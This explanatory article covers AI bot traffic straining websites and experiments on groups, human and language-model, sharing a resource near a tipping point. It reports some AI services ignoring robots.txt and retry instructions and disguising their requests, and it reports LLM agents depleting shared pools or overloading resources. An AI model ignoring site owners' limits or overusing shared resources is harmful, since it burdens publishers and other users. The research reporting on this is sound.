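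Suppose a website's connection can carry 100 units of traffic. Readers normally use 40, and big news doubles that to 80. If bots add 15 units, the website's bill goes up, but the connection can still carry the surge. If they add 25, the bill is slightly higher, and the next surge brings traffic to 105 units, more than the connection can carry. The difference would be hard to notice on an ordinary day, when total traffic would be 55 or 65 units.

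### What Cloudflare's 57.5% measures

In early June 2026, programs made 57.5% of requests for web pages and people made the rest, according to TechCentral, which cites data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* put the programs' share at about 56%, with a peak of 62% in the preceding week.

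VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that Cloudflare's figure excludes video streaming, mobile apps and total bandwidth. Other companies count differently. Fortune (2026) reports that the French security firm Thales puts the automated share of traffic at 53% and says bots overtook humans in 2023.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, attributes the crossover to AI agents, but the 57.5% covers bots of every kind. VPNCentral cites an earlier Cloudflare report in which AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests on average in 2025. Either AI bots multiplied within months, or much of the automated traffic comes from other programs or from AI bots that Cloudflare can't recognise. The human share is uncertain too. Wikipedia counted a wave of disguised bots as human readers until it improved its detection, according to heise online's *Wikipedia: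 Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of user attention or server load. An agent may open 20 pages for a user who reads one sentence of the answer. Server load also depends on how much work the server does to produce each page.

South Africa's Internet Service Providers' Association told TechCentral that fears about non-human traffic are old. In 1995, the network engineer Robert Metcalfe wrongly predicted that the internet would collapse by the end of 1996. The association considers about a quarter of non-human traffic useful, including search indexing and network monitoring. It worries more about local publishers losing income when AI systems use their articles to answer questions.

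The association is probably right that page requests alone won't overwhelm the networks its members run. A hundred requests a second for 158-kilobyte pages use only about 126 megabits a second, which a large provider would hardly notice. But a small website that builds each page from a database may not be able to serve a hundred pages a second.

### Training, search and errands for a user

Lee and Becker's Cloudflare post *Your site, your rules* distinguishes bots by purpose. Training crawlers collect pages to train a model, search crawlers build an index for answering later questions, and agents fetch pages for a particular user, who is often waiting for the result. Crawlers can usually work slowly or at night, but agents are more likely to arrive when people are interested in a page, so they can add to the traffic peaks that readers cause.

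Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers with several purposes made another 36%. Google's crawler is one of these, so a site can't keep its content out of Google's AI products without also keeping it out of Google Search. However, the trend in training depends on which crawlers are counted. *terms.txt* (2026) cites another Cloudflare series, limited to AI crawlers, in which training already made up 79% of requests in July 2025.

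An agent can put far more load on a server than a person viewing the same pages. Václav Skála of the Czech hosting company vshosting told Lupa.cz that he had asked Perplexity, an AI search service, to recommend a gift from a simple online shop. He said Perplexity sent about 20 requests at once, opening categories and products that a person would have clicked through one by one.

If the shop's server can build ten pages a second, a person who opens 20 pages over ten minutes never causes a queue, but 20 requests at once keep the server busy for two seconds, and the next customer waits that long. The bandwidth bill is the same in both cases. Skála added that some of his clients have a thousand domains on one server, and bots that visit several of them at once can use up all the server's resources.

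He ran only one informal test, and his company has an interest in promoting its own bot protection. Chen and colleagues tested AI search services more systematically between September and November 2026, using websites they controlled. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services sent a median of one request per question, and xAI's sent six in parallel. The test questions concerned a single page, so comparing products would probably take more requests.

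When the test server returned an "unavailable" error with an instruction to wait ten seconds, none of the services waited and then retried. Anthropic's gave up, OpenAI's retried too early, and xAI's sent its usual parallel requests. After a different server error, OpenAI's service sent three to eight requests for one question. Early retries can help keep an overloaded server down.

AI services can also save a website work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one user's question from a page they had fetched for another, so when many people ask about the same article, its publisher may receive only one request. But the answers can be out of date, by about half an hour with OpenAI and by a day or more with the other two.

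### Why bots cost more per request

Large websites serve popular pages from a cache, usually close to the reader, but have to serve rarely visited pages from their main servers, which takes more work. Readers tend to want the same few pages, while crawlers work through the whole site. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* that AI crawlers' requests involve little reuse of the same content.

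Suppose the cache can answer 95% of readers' requests but only 40% of bots' requests. The main servers then handle 50 of every 1,000 requests from readers and 600 of every 1,000 from bots. If a site that had only human readers starts getting an equal number of bot requests, its total traffic doubles, but the load on its main servers rises thirteenfold.

Wikimedia's figures show a smaller gap. Bots make about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that is most expensive to serve. If page views were the only source of that traffic, a bot's page view would cause about three and a half times as much of it as a person's. Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bots use every available way into the site, so the true ratio may differ.

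Some of this cost may be avoidable. In a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article, the Wikipedia editor HaeB objected that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its images for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to scrape them. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia offers in bulk, because their operators want a tool that works on any site.

In February, an online shop hosted by vshosting turned off its bot protection for twelve days to see whether it was needed. The number of busy processor cores on its server rose from the usual five to twelve, which suggests that bots caused more than half of the load. Total traffic on vshosting's network had grown by only about 14.5% in a year, so a host that watched only its bandwidth could have missed the problem.

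Bots can also push popular pages out of the cache, so that a site has to do more work to serve its readers. Kim, Seo and Jeong (2026), in *Beyond Bot Labels*, replayed 12.7 million requests to a Polish online shop through a simulated cache. Whenever a shopper requested something that had dropped out of the cache, the researchers attributed the harm to the visit that had pushed it out. The worst 1% of visits caused 48.8% of this harm, and about half of that share came from visits without a bot label. The data are from 2019 and 2020, so they can't show what today's AI agents do, but they suggest that a site that looks only for declared bots will miss much of the damage.

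### Two sites that went down

On 17 May 2026, the AI news site The Decoder became hard to reach. According to its *Sorry for the outages*, bots pushed its servers to their limit and the database connection dropped several times over a weekend. Its hosting provider blocked one user agent, the name a browser or bot gives when it requests a page. This reduced bot traffic but also locked out some readers. The Decoder suspected Perplexity in particular, but it published no traffic figures, so we can't tell how close to the limit the site had been before the outages.

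The Numbers, a film data site with over eight million visitors a year, had a much longer outage. Its founder, Bruce Nash, told Follows that only 10% of its traffic came from people. AI training crawlers increased the load from 2024, and he attributes a second spike in December 2025 to AI agents. By early 2026, his team was spending about 90% of its time keeping the site running. The servers collapsed on 5 March. A bare-bones version of the site went online eight days later, and the team then had to rebuild the rest.

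Hackaday attributes the collapse of The Numbers' site to heavy traffic, but Follows leaves the cause open. The site's logs also showed programs looking for a way to break in. Polymarket, a betting site, uses The Numbers' figures to settle bets on opening weekends, so someone who saw them early could make money. Nash's team kept the old server off because they expected someone to bring it down again, possibly within minutes.

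The case is therefore weak evidence of a tipping point in server load, but good evidence that crawlers take up working time, which isn't included in bandwidth bills. According to Follows, the founder of SourceHut, a code-hosting service, also reported spending between 20% and 100% of his working week dealing with AI crawlers.

### Delays, limits, blocks and payments

Website owners use several rules against bots, and few of them deal with both kinds of damage.

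| Rule | Effect on the bill | Effect on outages |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl delay | Small, because crawlers can still fetch every page later | Prevents bursts from crawlers that obey |
| Rate limit on each client | Caps what one client can cost | Prevents a flood from one client, but not from many at once |
| Blocking | Removes the cost of the bots it catches | Helps, unless the bots are disguised |
| Fixed payment per crawl | Covers the cost or keeps crawlers away | Small, because the price stays the same when servers are busy |
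| Payment per use | Can cover the cost, but gives no reason to fetch less | None |

A site can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to ask them to wait between requests. With a ten-second delay, a crawler would need about 231 days to fetch the roughly two million pages that The Numbers had, so crawler operators have a reason to ignore the instruction. Even if a hundred crawlers obeyed it, they would send ten requests a second in total. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI and xAI did not follow robots.txt at all, while Anthropic's service read it before fetching pages.

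Rate limits are threshold rules that a site can enforce itself. Sports Reference's *Bot/Scraping/Crawler Traffic on Sports-Reference.com Sites* (2022) limits bots to 20 requests a minute on most of its sites. An agent could send all 20 at once and stay within the limit. Wikimedia's policy for media files handles bursts better because it allows each bot only two connections at a time and 25 megabits a second. At that speed, downloading the 73 terabytes from Read the Docs would take about nine months.

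A count of requests also gives equal weight to easy and difficult ones. Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, addressed this in July 2026 by setting separate limits for different types of request (Crossref, *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026).

A limit on each client fails if the site can't tell which requests belong together. The requests from xAI came from more than a thousand networks and looked like those of ordinary browsers. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) describes low limits for anonymous requests and higher ones for identified users, which rewards programs that identify themselves. At the time, about a third of requests to Wikimedia's programming interfaces were unidentified.

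Blocking has the same weakness, and it can also keep out useful bots. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 its default for new customers would be to block training crawlers and agents, but not search crawlers, on pages with advertisements. Customers can change this default. The default protects advertising income more than servers, because a page without advertisements can take a server just as much work to generate.

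Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system in which a site charges crawlers a fixed price per request, so the penalty grows with each request. A crawler that doesn't agree to pay gets the error code 402, "Payment Required", instead of the page. This pricing suits a site whose bill rises in proportion to requests. It does little to prevent outages, because an extra request costs the crawler the same during a surge as when traffic is low. Cloudflare suggests that prices could vary with demand, but the first version did not include this.

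Publishers also want to be paid for their work. One cent per page would be about 900 times the bandwidth cost calculated from the Read the Docs case. Search engines used to compensate sites by sending them readers, but AI companies send far fewer. According to the Cloudflare data that Follows cites, Google crawls about five pages for every visitor it sends, OpenAI over 1,000 and Anthropic over 38,000.

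In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would base payments on how often AI services use a page, because a company can crawl a page once and use it a thousand times (TechCentral.ie, 2026). This is fairer to the publisher, but it doesn't account for the load on the website's server, which comes from fetching the page and not from using a stored copy. If payment depends only on use, an AI company pays the same whether it keeps a copy or fetches the page a thousand times, so the site would still need to charge for fetching or limit it.

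## Experiments with people who must stay short of a tipping point

When a fishery or server is close to collapse, many parties have to cut their use at once, and each would prefer the others to do it. Economists have studied this problem by having groups of people play games for money. They usually had climate treaties in mind, but the same reasoning applies to fisheries and servers.

Knowing where a tipping point lies can help a group stay short of it. Suppose ten fishers know that a stock will collapse if they catch more than 100 tonnes between them, and nine of them stop at 10 tonnes each. If the tenth catches more than 10 tonnes, the stock collapses for all of them, so even a selfish fisher would stop at 10 tonnes.

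Economists call this a coordination game. No member gains by abandoning restraint while the others hold back, but holding back alone is useless if the others have already stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each member gains by abandoning restraint whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back.

### A game with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with students at the University of Magdeburg, who played once in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for units of restraint. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip a student contributed paid all ten players €0.05, representing gradual harm avoided. If the group contributed too few chips, it crossed the tipping point and each player lost €15. Each student also had €20 that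 they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could lose money overall.

In the simplest version, the players knew that they needed 150 chips. They could buy only 100 cheap ones between them, so they also needed 50 expensive ones. If all ten players contributed 15 chips, each added €12.50 to the €20. If one player contributed nothing while the others still gave 15, that player added only €2.75. If nobody contributed, everyone lost €4 of the €20.

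Free-riding can pay again when the players don't know exactly how many chips they need. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out when this happens. Suppose every number between *Q*min and *Q*max is equally likely. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/(*Q*max − *Q*min). If *X* is each player's loss in a disaster, *c*B the price of an expensive chip and *b* the amount that each chip pays back to its buyer, a selfish player will buy another expensive chip only if

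*X*/(*Q*max − *Q*min) ≥ *c*B − *b*

The group can therefore sustain full restraint only if the range is no wider than *X*/(*c*B − *b*), which is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, an expensive chip reduces the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to its buyer, more than the net cost of €0.95. With a range of 140 to 160, the chip reduces the risk by only five points and is worth €0.75.

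That same chip is worth ten times as much to the group, so a single decision-maker would still pay for complete safety. But each player counts only their own share. If the other nine contribute 16 chips each, the tenth can leave out the six expensive ones. This saves €5.70 but creates a 30% risk of losing €15, for an expected gain of €1.20. If everyone reasons this way, the group contributes only 100 chips and disaster is certain.

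### What the students did

The 2014 paper compares five versions of the game, with ten groups in each.

| Chips needed | Average contributed by a group | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with a probability of 30% to 80% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
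| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None for certain, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 reduced the average contribution by 36 chips. The best group in the third row contributed 139 chips, just too few to have any chance.

These results fit the prediction well, but they don't show that behaviour changes at exactly 15.8, because no group faced a range between 10 and 20. The evidence is also weaker than the total of 500 students suggests, because the first and last rows come from the 2012 experiment and the later study added only 300 students.

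The students were less selfish than the theory predicted. According to the theory, nobody would contribute anything in the last three rows. In the last row, 30% contributed nothing, but 36% contributed exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Those ten chips cost their buyer €0.50 after the payback and gave the other nine players €4.50 in total.

Before choosing, each player could propose a group total and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding. When players knew that they needed 150 chips, most proposed 150 and kept their pledges. Two groups failed, each because one player contributed far less than promised. When players knew only that the number needed was between 100 and 200, they proposed more on average but contributed about half as much, using their pledges to encourage others to contribute.

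In another version from 2012, players knew that they needed 150 chips, but the loss if they fell short could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided disaster, so not knowing the size of the loss did no harm. This makes sense because the average loss was still €15, and a single missing chip could still trigger a loss. A group trying to protect a fish stock may therefore benefit more from finding the point at which the stock would collapse than from finding out exactly how much a collapse would cost.

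### Warnings that arrive halfway

People often learn more about a tipping point as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended up below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Before the sixth round, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

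| Amount the group needed | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, while the vague one made little difference. The rise in the chance of success from 42% to 61% could be due to luck, because each version had only ten groups. Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. Paying $22 per player would have made a group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups paid that much.

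Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty undermined cooperation, but their calculations suggest this overstates the problem. With the widest range, players would have had to pay all their money to be certain of safety. The best plan for a group was to pay about $107 and accept a 44% chance of success, and the groups came close to that. Purely selfish players would have stopped at about $11. Repeated rounds may have helped, since players could see whether the others were doing their part.

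A warning may also reveal that the tipping point is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this online with 750 people in groups of five, where each person started with 40 tokens. Some groups first knew only that they needed to contribute between 50 and 150 tokens in total, then learned halfway that they needed between 145 and 155. They raised their contributions sharply, but only 36% of these groups reached 150. Among groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, 28% reached it.

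The warning probably came too late for many groups. A group on course for 100 tokens would have paid 50 by the halfway point, so to reach 150, all five players would have had to pay the maximum in every remaining round. The warning still seemed to help with the original goal. All the groups that received it paid at least 100 tokens, compared with 80% of those that kept the range of 50 to 150 throughout.

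In the same experiment, groups that knew the tipping point didn't always avoid it. All of them succeeded when they needed 100 tokens, but only 64% did when they needed 150. The higher target makes trust more important. A player who pays 30 tokens keeps 10 if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails, while a player whose refusal causes the group to fail keeps 4. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the others will do their share. With a target of 100 tokens, a one-in-nine chance is enough.

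Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups facing an uncertain tipping point cooperated more than groups facing only gradual damage. This extra cooperation reduces gradual damage even if the group still crosses the tipping point.

### When nobody knows the odds

In these experiments, players knew that every number in the range was equally likely. Real groups often don't know the odds, which economists call ambiguity. To recreate this, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, had 300 students play a similar ten-round game. In one version, a student in another room distributed 50 balls over a grid without knowing what they were for. The pattern of balls set the odds of each possible target, and neither the players nor the researchers knew the pattern during the game.

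When players knew that they needed €120, all ten groups paid at least that much. When the target was uncertain but the odds were known, two groups in ten did so in each of two versions. When the odds were unknown, one group did so in one version and none did in the other. Contributions were lowest when the odds were unknown, but there were too few groups to tell how much worse unknown odds are than known odds.

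Groups facing the same unknown odds also varied widely in how much they paid. One group paid €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while another paid €14 and €118. Groups that paid more in the first round generally paid more in total, perhaps because their players were more generous. But 31% of all players said they had paid less after seeing low contributions from others, while only 6% said they had paid more after seeing high ones.

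These results complicate the free-riding explanation. In this game, the possible targets with known odds were €20 apart, yet no player could gain by abandoning the group's best total alone. Most groups still fell short of it. Many totals were almost equally good, so players had less reason to hold out for any particular one.

Uncertainty doesn't always reduce cooperation. Dannenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which moderate uncertainty helped, or in which uncertainty raised contributions when success was especially valuable. The formula for the poker-chip game gives a possible reason. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, groups could sustain full restraint with an uncertainty range of up to 31.6 chips, so cooperation doesn't fail at a fixed percentage of uncertainty.

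### Making an announced limit count

A regulator who can't locate a natural tipping point can announce a limit and penalise crossing it. Suppose the tipping point in the poker-chip game lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the organiser asks for 200 and fines every player if the total falls short. Without the fine, if nine players contribute 20 chips each, the tenth does best by contributing only the ten cheap ones, which saves €9.50 and adds €1.50 in expected losses from a disaster. A fine of more than €8 outweighs that gain, and nobody has to pay it if everyone cooperates.

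Barrett and Dannenberg give the Montreal Protocol as a real example of this approach. The treaty, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not take part. A country that would lose more from the restrictions than it gains by free-riding will want to join, as long as it expects others to join too.

A server operator could similarly set a limit below the point of failure. If the server might fail anywhere between 40,000 and 60,000 requests an hour, the operator could announce a limit of 40,000 and suspend all assistants for ten minutes whenever traffic exceeds it. A short suspension does much less harm than a crash, and it still gives every developer a known point to avoid. But it would also punish users whose assistants held back. Penalising only the assistants that exceed their share would be fairer, but the operator would have to know which requests belong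 to whom.

Members also need to believe that the limit will hold. Canada set its 1989 cod quota at almost twice the level its own target rate implied, and fishers who expect such exceptions have little reason to limit their catch. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set their limit because people would not believe in one chosen by politicians.

Members also need to see the total, although a low total can discourage them. In the game with a known target of €120, groups that started slowly caught up. When the target was uncertain, a slow start was more often followed by low contributions. An operator should therefore publish a firm limit along with the total.

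Telling each member their share also helps. In the poker-chip game, 155 chips, unlike 150, could not be divided evenly among ten players, so some had to contribute 16 and others 15 without agreeing who would do which. Interim targets may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which a halfway target modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final target.

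The drawback of a very cautious limit is that it requires more restraint. The online experiment showed that some groups will fail to meet a demanding target even when everyone knows exactly what it is.

### What may not carry over

The players in these games risked small sums, and within each group they had the same money and faced the same choices. Companies and countries differ in wealth and in how much they would lose in a disaster, so they may disagree about what a fair share is. Many students gave up a little money to help the others. An assistant that maximises only its own user's payoff wouldn't do that, so such assistants may do worse than the students did. Researchers have separately tested language models in similar games.

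The groups were also small. In a large group, nobody can predict the total exactly, which has much the same effect as not knowing the tipping point. Suppose everyone in the poker-chip game aims for the right total, but each player's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of two chips. With nine other players, one more chip has at most about a 7% chance of preventing disaster, so it is worth about €1 to its buyer, just above its net cost of €0.95. With 9,999 other players, the chance is at most 0.2% and the chip is worth about €0.03. The problem is smaller for a developer who sets one policy for many assistants, because that policy can noticeably shift the total.

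## Experiments with AI agents that share a limited resource

Researchers have also had language models play games about shared resources. Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In GovSim, a group of agents shares a renewable resource, such as a fishing lake, and each agent decides how much to take in every round.

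*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a version in which five agents share a lake that starts with 100 units of fish. The fish left after each of the 12 rounds double, up to a maximum of 100, so the agents can together take 50 units a round indefinitely. If they try to take 60 a round, the lake is empty in the third round.

Most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and extended it to other languages. Some later results are better, partly because the games differ. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles in the same way. The pool lasted all 12 rounds in each of five runs with GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Llama 3.3, but in only two runs with o4-mini.

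In Borah's game, an agent gives up fairly little by holding back. It earns one point for every $3 it takes, but all four agents also share whatever is left in the pool, so taking $3 lowers every agent's score by 0.75 points, including its own. After both effects, the taker is 0.25 points ahead and the group's total score is 2 points lower.

A pool can therefore survive without being managed well. A group would earn the most, 1,440 points, by taking nothing. The GPT-5 agents took at least the sustainable $60 a round on average and earned 925. The GPT-4o agents took about a fifth less than the sustainable amount and earned 1,052. The GPT-5 agents behaved as if they were under a threshold rule, keeping the pool alive but ignoring the damage below the limit.

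Rehm's lake is harder because each agent needs seven units a round to survive. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, 72.5% of groups still had at least one living member after 12 rounds. Only 52.5% of groups kept all five agents alive, although the agents together needed just 35 of the 50 units they could safely take each round.

### Three kinds of damage in one experiment

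Willis and colleagues compared three games with different damage structures, using the same models and method. Two were described earlier, one in which players contribute to prevent a disaster and one in which they harvest a stock that regrows. The third is a public goods game. Each player can contribute 1, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. Each refusal lowers the group's total payoff by 1, however many others refuse, so the damage curve is linear.

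The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program, which played the rounds in place of the model. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy, using that word or a synonym such as "opportunistic", and half asked for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic". Each combination of model, attitude and game had 512 programs, for a total of 9,216. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each program received only the number of other players who had cooperated in the previous round.

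The researchers then mixed each model's selfish and collective programs in different proportions, in groups of 4 to 256. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. Welfare fell in all three games as the selfish share grew, but the models differed:

- In the public good game, welfare with Claude and GPT collapsed when the collective share dropped to about 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish, because its selfish programs were more willing to contribute.
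- In the disaster game, Claude needed about 40% collective programs to do well, GPT about 45% and Gemini about 50%.
- In the harvesting game, Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix. In groups of 64, it reached only 50% even when every program was collective. Claude and GPT did well in groups of any size if all the programs were collective.

Welfare collapses even though the game's damage is linear, because the programs react to each other and so create a tipping point. GPT's most typical collective program for the public good game contributes as long as at least half the group did so in the previous round. Its most typical selfish program does not contribute at first, but starts after two rounds in which at least half of the others did.

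In a group of 64 containing only these two programs, if 32 are collective players, everyone contributes from the third round until the last, when the selfish players stop, and welfare is over 92%. With 31 collective players, nobody contributes after the first round, and welfare is about 2%. Even with a linear damage curve, then, results can change abruptly if each agent's restraint depends on what the others do.

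### What happens when users copy success

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change their assistant's model and attitude. In each generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64, and each compared results with one other user picked at random. The better the other user had done, the more likely they were to copy that user's choice. After 2,000 generations, the average results were:

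| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good (linear damage) | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster (jump at half) | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvest (renewable stock) | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23% is no better than the other results for large groups, although it looks better. The worst outcome in the disaster game is for 31 of the 64 players to pay, because they lose their money and prevent nothing, so a group in which nobody ever pays still scores about 24%. The large groups scored slightly lower than that, and in practice they never prevented the disaster.

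Small groups favor cooperation for two reasons. A player in the public good game who contributes 1 gets 0.50 back in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup. If half of all users choose a collective attitude, one in 16 groups of four will have only collective members, who will earn enough for others to copy them. This almost never happens in groups of 64.

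The model contributes as much as the attitude to the high welfare in the small harvesting groups. By the end, 84% of users in these groups had chosen Gemini, about half of them with a selfish attitude. Selfish Gemini programs preserve the stock well enough when only four players share it.

These results depend on how strongly users respond to success, though large groups did badly in every case. In groups of 64, welfare in the three games was 19%, 26% and 24% when the researchers made imitation four times weaker, and 1%, 24% and 8% when they made it four times stronger.

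### Why agents pay too much near a tipping point

In the disaster game, too many players can also pay. The best result is for exactly half of them to pay, since further payments are wasted. Yet GPT's collective programs paid in 91% of the situations that can arise in a four-player game, Claude's in 79% and Gemini's in 70%. If 91% of a group of 64 pay, about 26 of the 58 payments are wasted.

Some extra payment makes sense because the players can't agree on who should pay. If each of 64 players pays with a probability of 50%, the group falls short 45% of the time. At 65%, it falls short less than 1% of the time and wastes about ten payments. But a payment rate of 91% is far higher than this safety margin requires.

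Paying too much also makes the group easier to exploit. When 58 players pay, anyone who stops saves money without causing a disaster. Other users see that this person earns more and copy them, possibly until too few people pay to prevent the disaster. An assistant told only to be altruistic may therefore be poor at keeping a group from crossing a tipping point. It would do better with a stated share to pay, so that it can tell when it has done enough.

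### Coin flips against learning agents

In these games, agents overuse the resource because they prefer their own gain. Agents can also overload a resource by misjudging what the others will do. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* tested this with seven agents and a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time.

The agents ran on six small language models, one of them used twice. In each round, a model received recent demand as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. Separate code turned this prediction into the probability that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent then either followed the forecast, by requesting access when there was probably room, or went against it. In some versions, agents learned from their results whether to follow the forecast. In one version, they also formed groups with agents that behaved similarly.

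The study compared these agents with agents that decide by a weighted coin flip. If the capacity is 2, for example, each of the seven agents requests access with a probability of 2/7.

When capacity was below about half the population, the coin flips caused the fewest overloads, and learning and a diversity of models made overloads more common. With a capacity of 1, the agents that learned and formed groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, whereas the coin flips would do so in about 26%. When capacity was above about 60% of the population, the learning agents almost never caused an overload, while the coin flips would in roughly a third of rounds.

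Part of the explanation is variance, or how much total demand swings from round to round. The variance caused by agents acting as a bloc grows with the square of the bloc's size. A bloc of seven can reach 7² = 49, while two opposing blocs of three and a single agent reach 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. When the resource was scarce, grouping therefore reduced overload by breaking up larger blocs. In a test with 15 agents, it reduced overload by 12 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, but increased it by 9 points when capacity was 67%.

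Average demand matters too. If one bloc of three agents tends to ask while the other holds back, demand stays at three or four, which is below a capacity of 5 but above a capacity of 2. This is why the results reverse when capacity is near half the population. Higher variance also doesn't always make overloads more frequent. If all seven agents asked together in 2/7 of rounds, they would overload a capacity of 2 in 29% of rounds, compared with 32% if each asked independently at the same rate, but they would exceed it by five units each time.

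The coin flips also have an unfair advantage because the experimenter sets their probability to match the capacity, so the study in effect compares random choice at a preset rate with learned behaviour. It recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars that share two chargers, but this works only if someone enters the number of cars and chargers.

The study also calls for caution because it is a preprint by a single author, and its models have 124 to 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind current assistants. Code outside the models grouped the agents, so the study can't show that agents would form such blocs by themselves. Its claim that some individuals profit from scarcity is misleading because an agent scores a point for staying away from an overloaded resource, so it can score highly while rarely being served.

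### Larger models did no better

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, a companion study, used larger models that were given the capacity. An agent gained a point if it requested access and demand stayed within capacity, or if it stayed away and the others exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8%, and agents deciding by coin flip would overload it in 31.25%.

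The scoring explains part of this. If the other three agents each flip a fair coin, requesting wins half the time, while staying away wins only when all three others request, which happens one time in eight. Self-interested agents would therefore request more than half the time. Neither choice has an advantage once every agent requests about 65% of the time, and the resource is then overloaded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that figure, but the larger ones went well above it.

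The comparison between larger and smaller models is not very reliable, because the 43 runs also varied the agents' personalities and how the agents added randomness to their choices. Personality had a large effect. With three agents, a capacity of 1 and only large models, groups told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, compared with 81% for groups told to expect past patterns to continue and 89% for groups of optimists.

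Some agents were instead too cautious. About a quarter of all the agents in the study asked for access in only 20% of rounds on average, and three of these went 100 rounds without being served. An operator who counts only overloads would never notice this. No type of agent settled into a steady rate of requests that matched the capacity. The simplest remedy would be to have ordinary code decide at random whether an agent asks in each round, much as code randomizes the delays between a client's retries.

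### An energy reserve with a visible stock

Scarce access is a flow harm, since each round starts afresh. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a stock harm, in which agents' overuse harms them later. Four copies of one model each manage a household with solar power and a battery. Each household falls 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short every night, for a group total of 11 kWh, and can cover its shortfall from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and refills fastest when half full, like the fish stock in Schaefer's model.

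The researchers kept demand the same and changed only how fast the reserve refilled. They ran each condition ten times, with 24 rounds per run. The table shows how far, on average, the reserve was below the level at which it refills fastest.

| Nightly demand as a share of the fastest possible refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
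| 110% | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 120% | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models preserved the reserve until demand exceeded the fastest refill rate, then began to drain it. In the last row, the reserve was nearly empty at the end of 29 of the 30 runs.

The agents could have avoided this with small sacrifices. In the last row, the reserve can regain at most 9.17 kWh a day, so the group's initial shortfall was less than 2 kWh, out of a total nightly demand of 40 kWh. They could switch off some appliances or give more of their daytime surplus to the reserve. The researchers calculated that a single planner would have kept the reserve at a healthy level in every condition.

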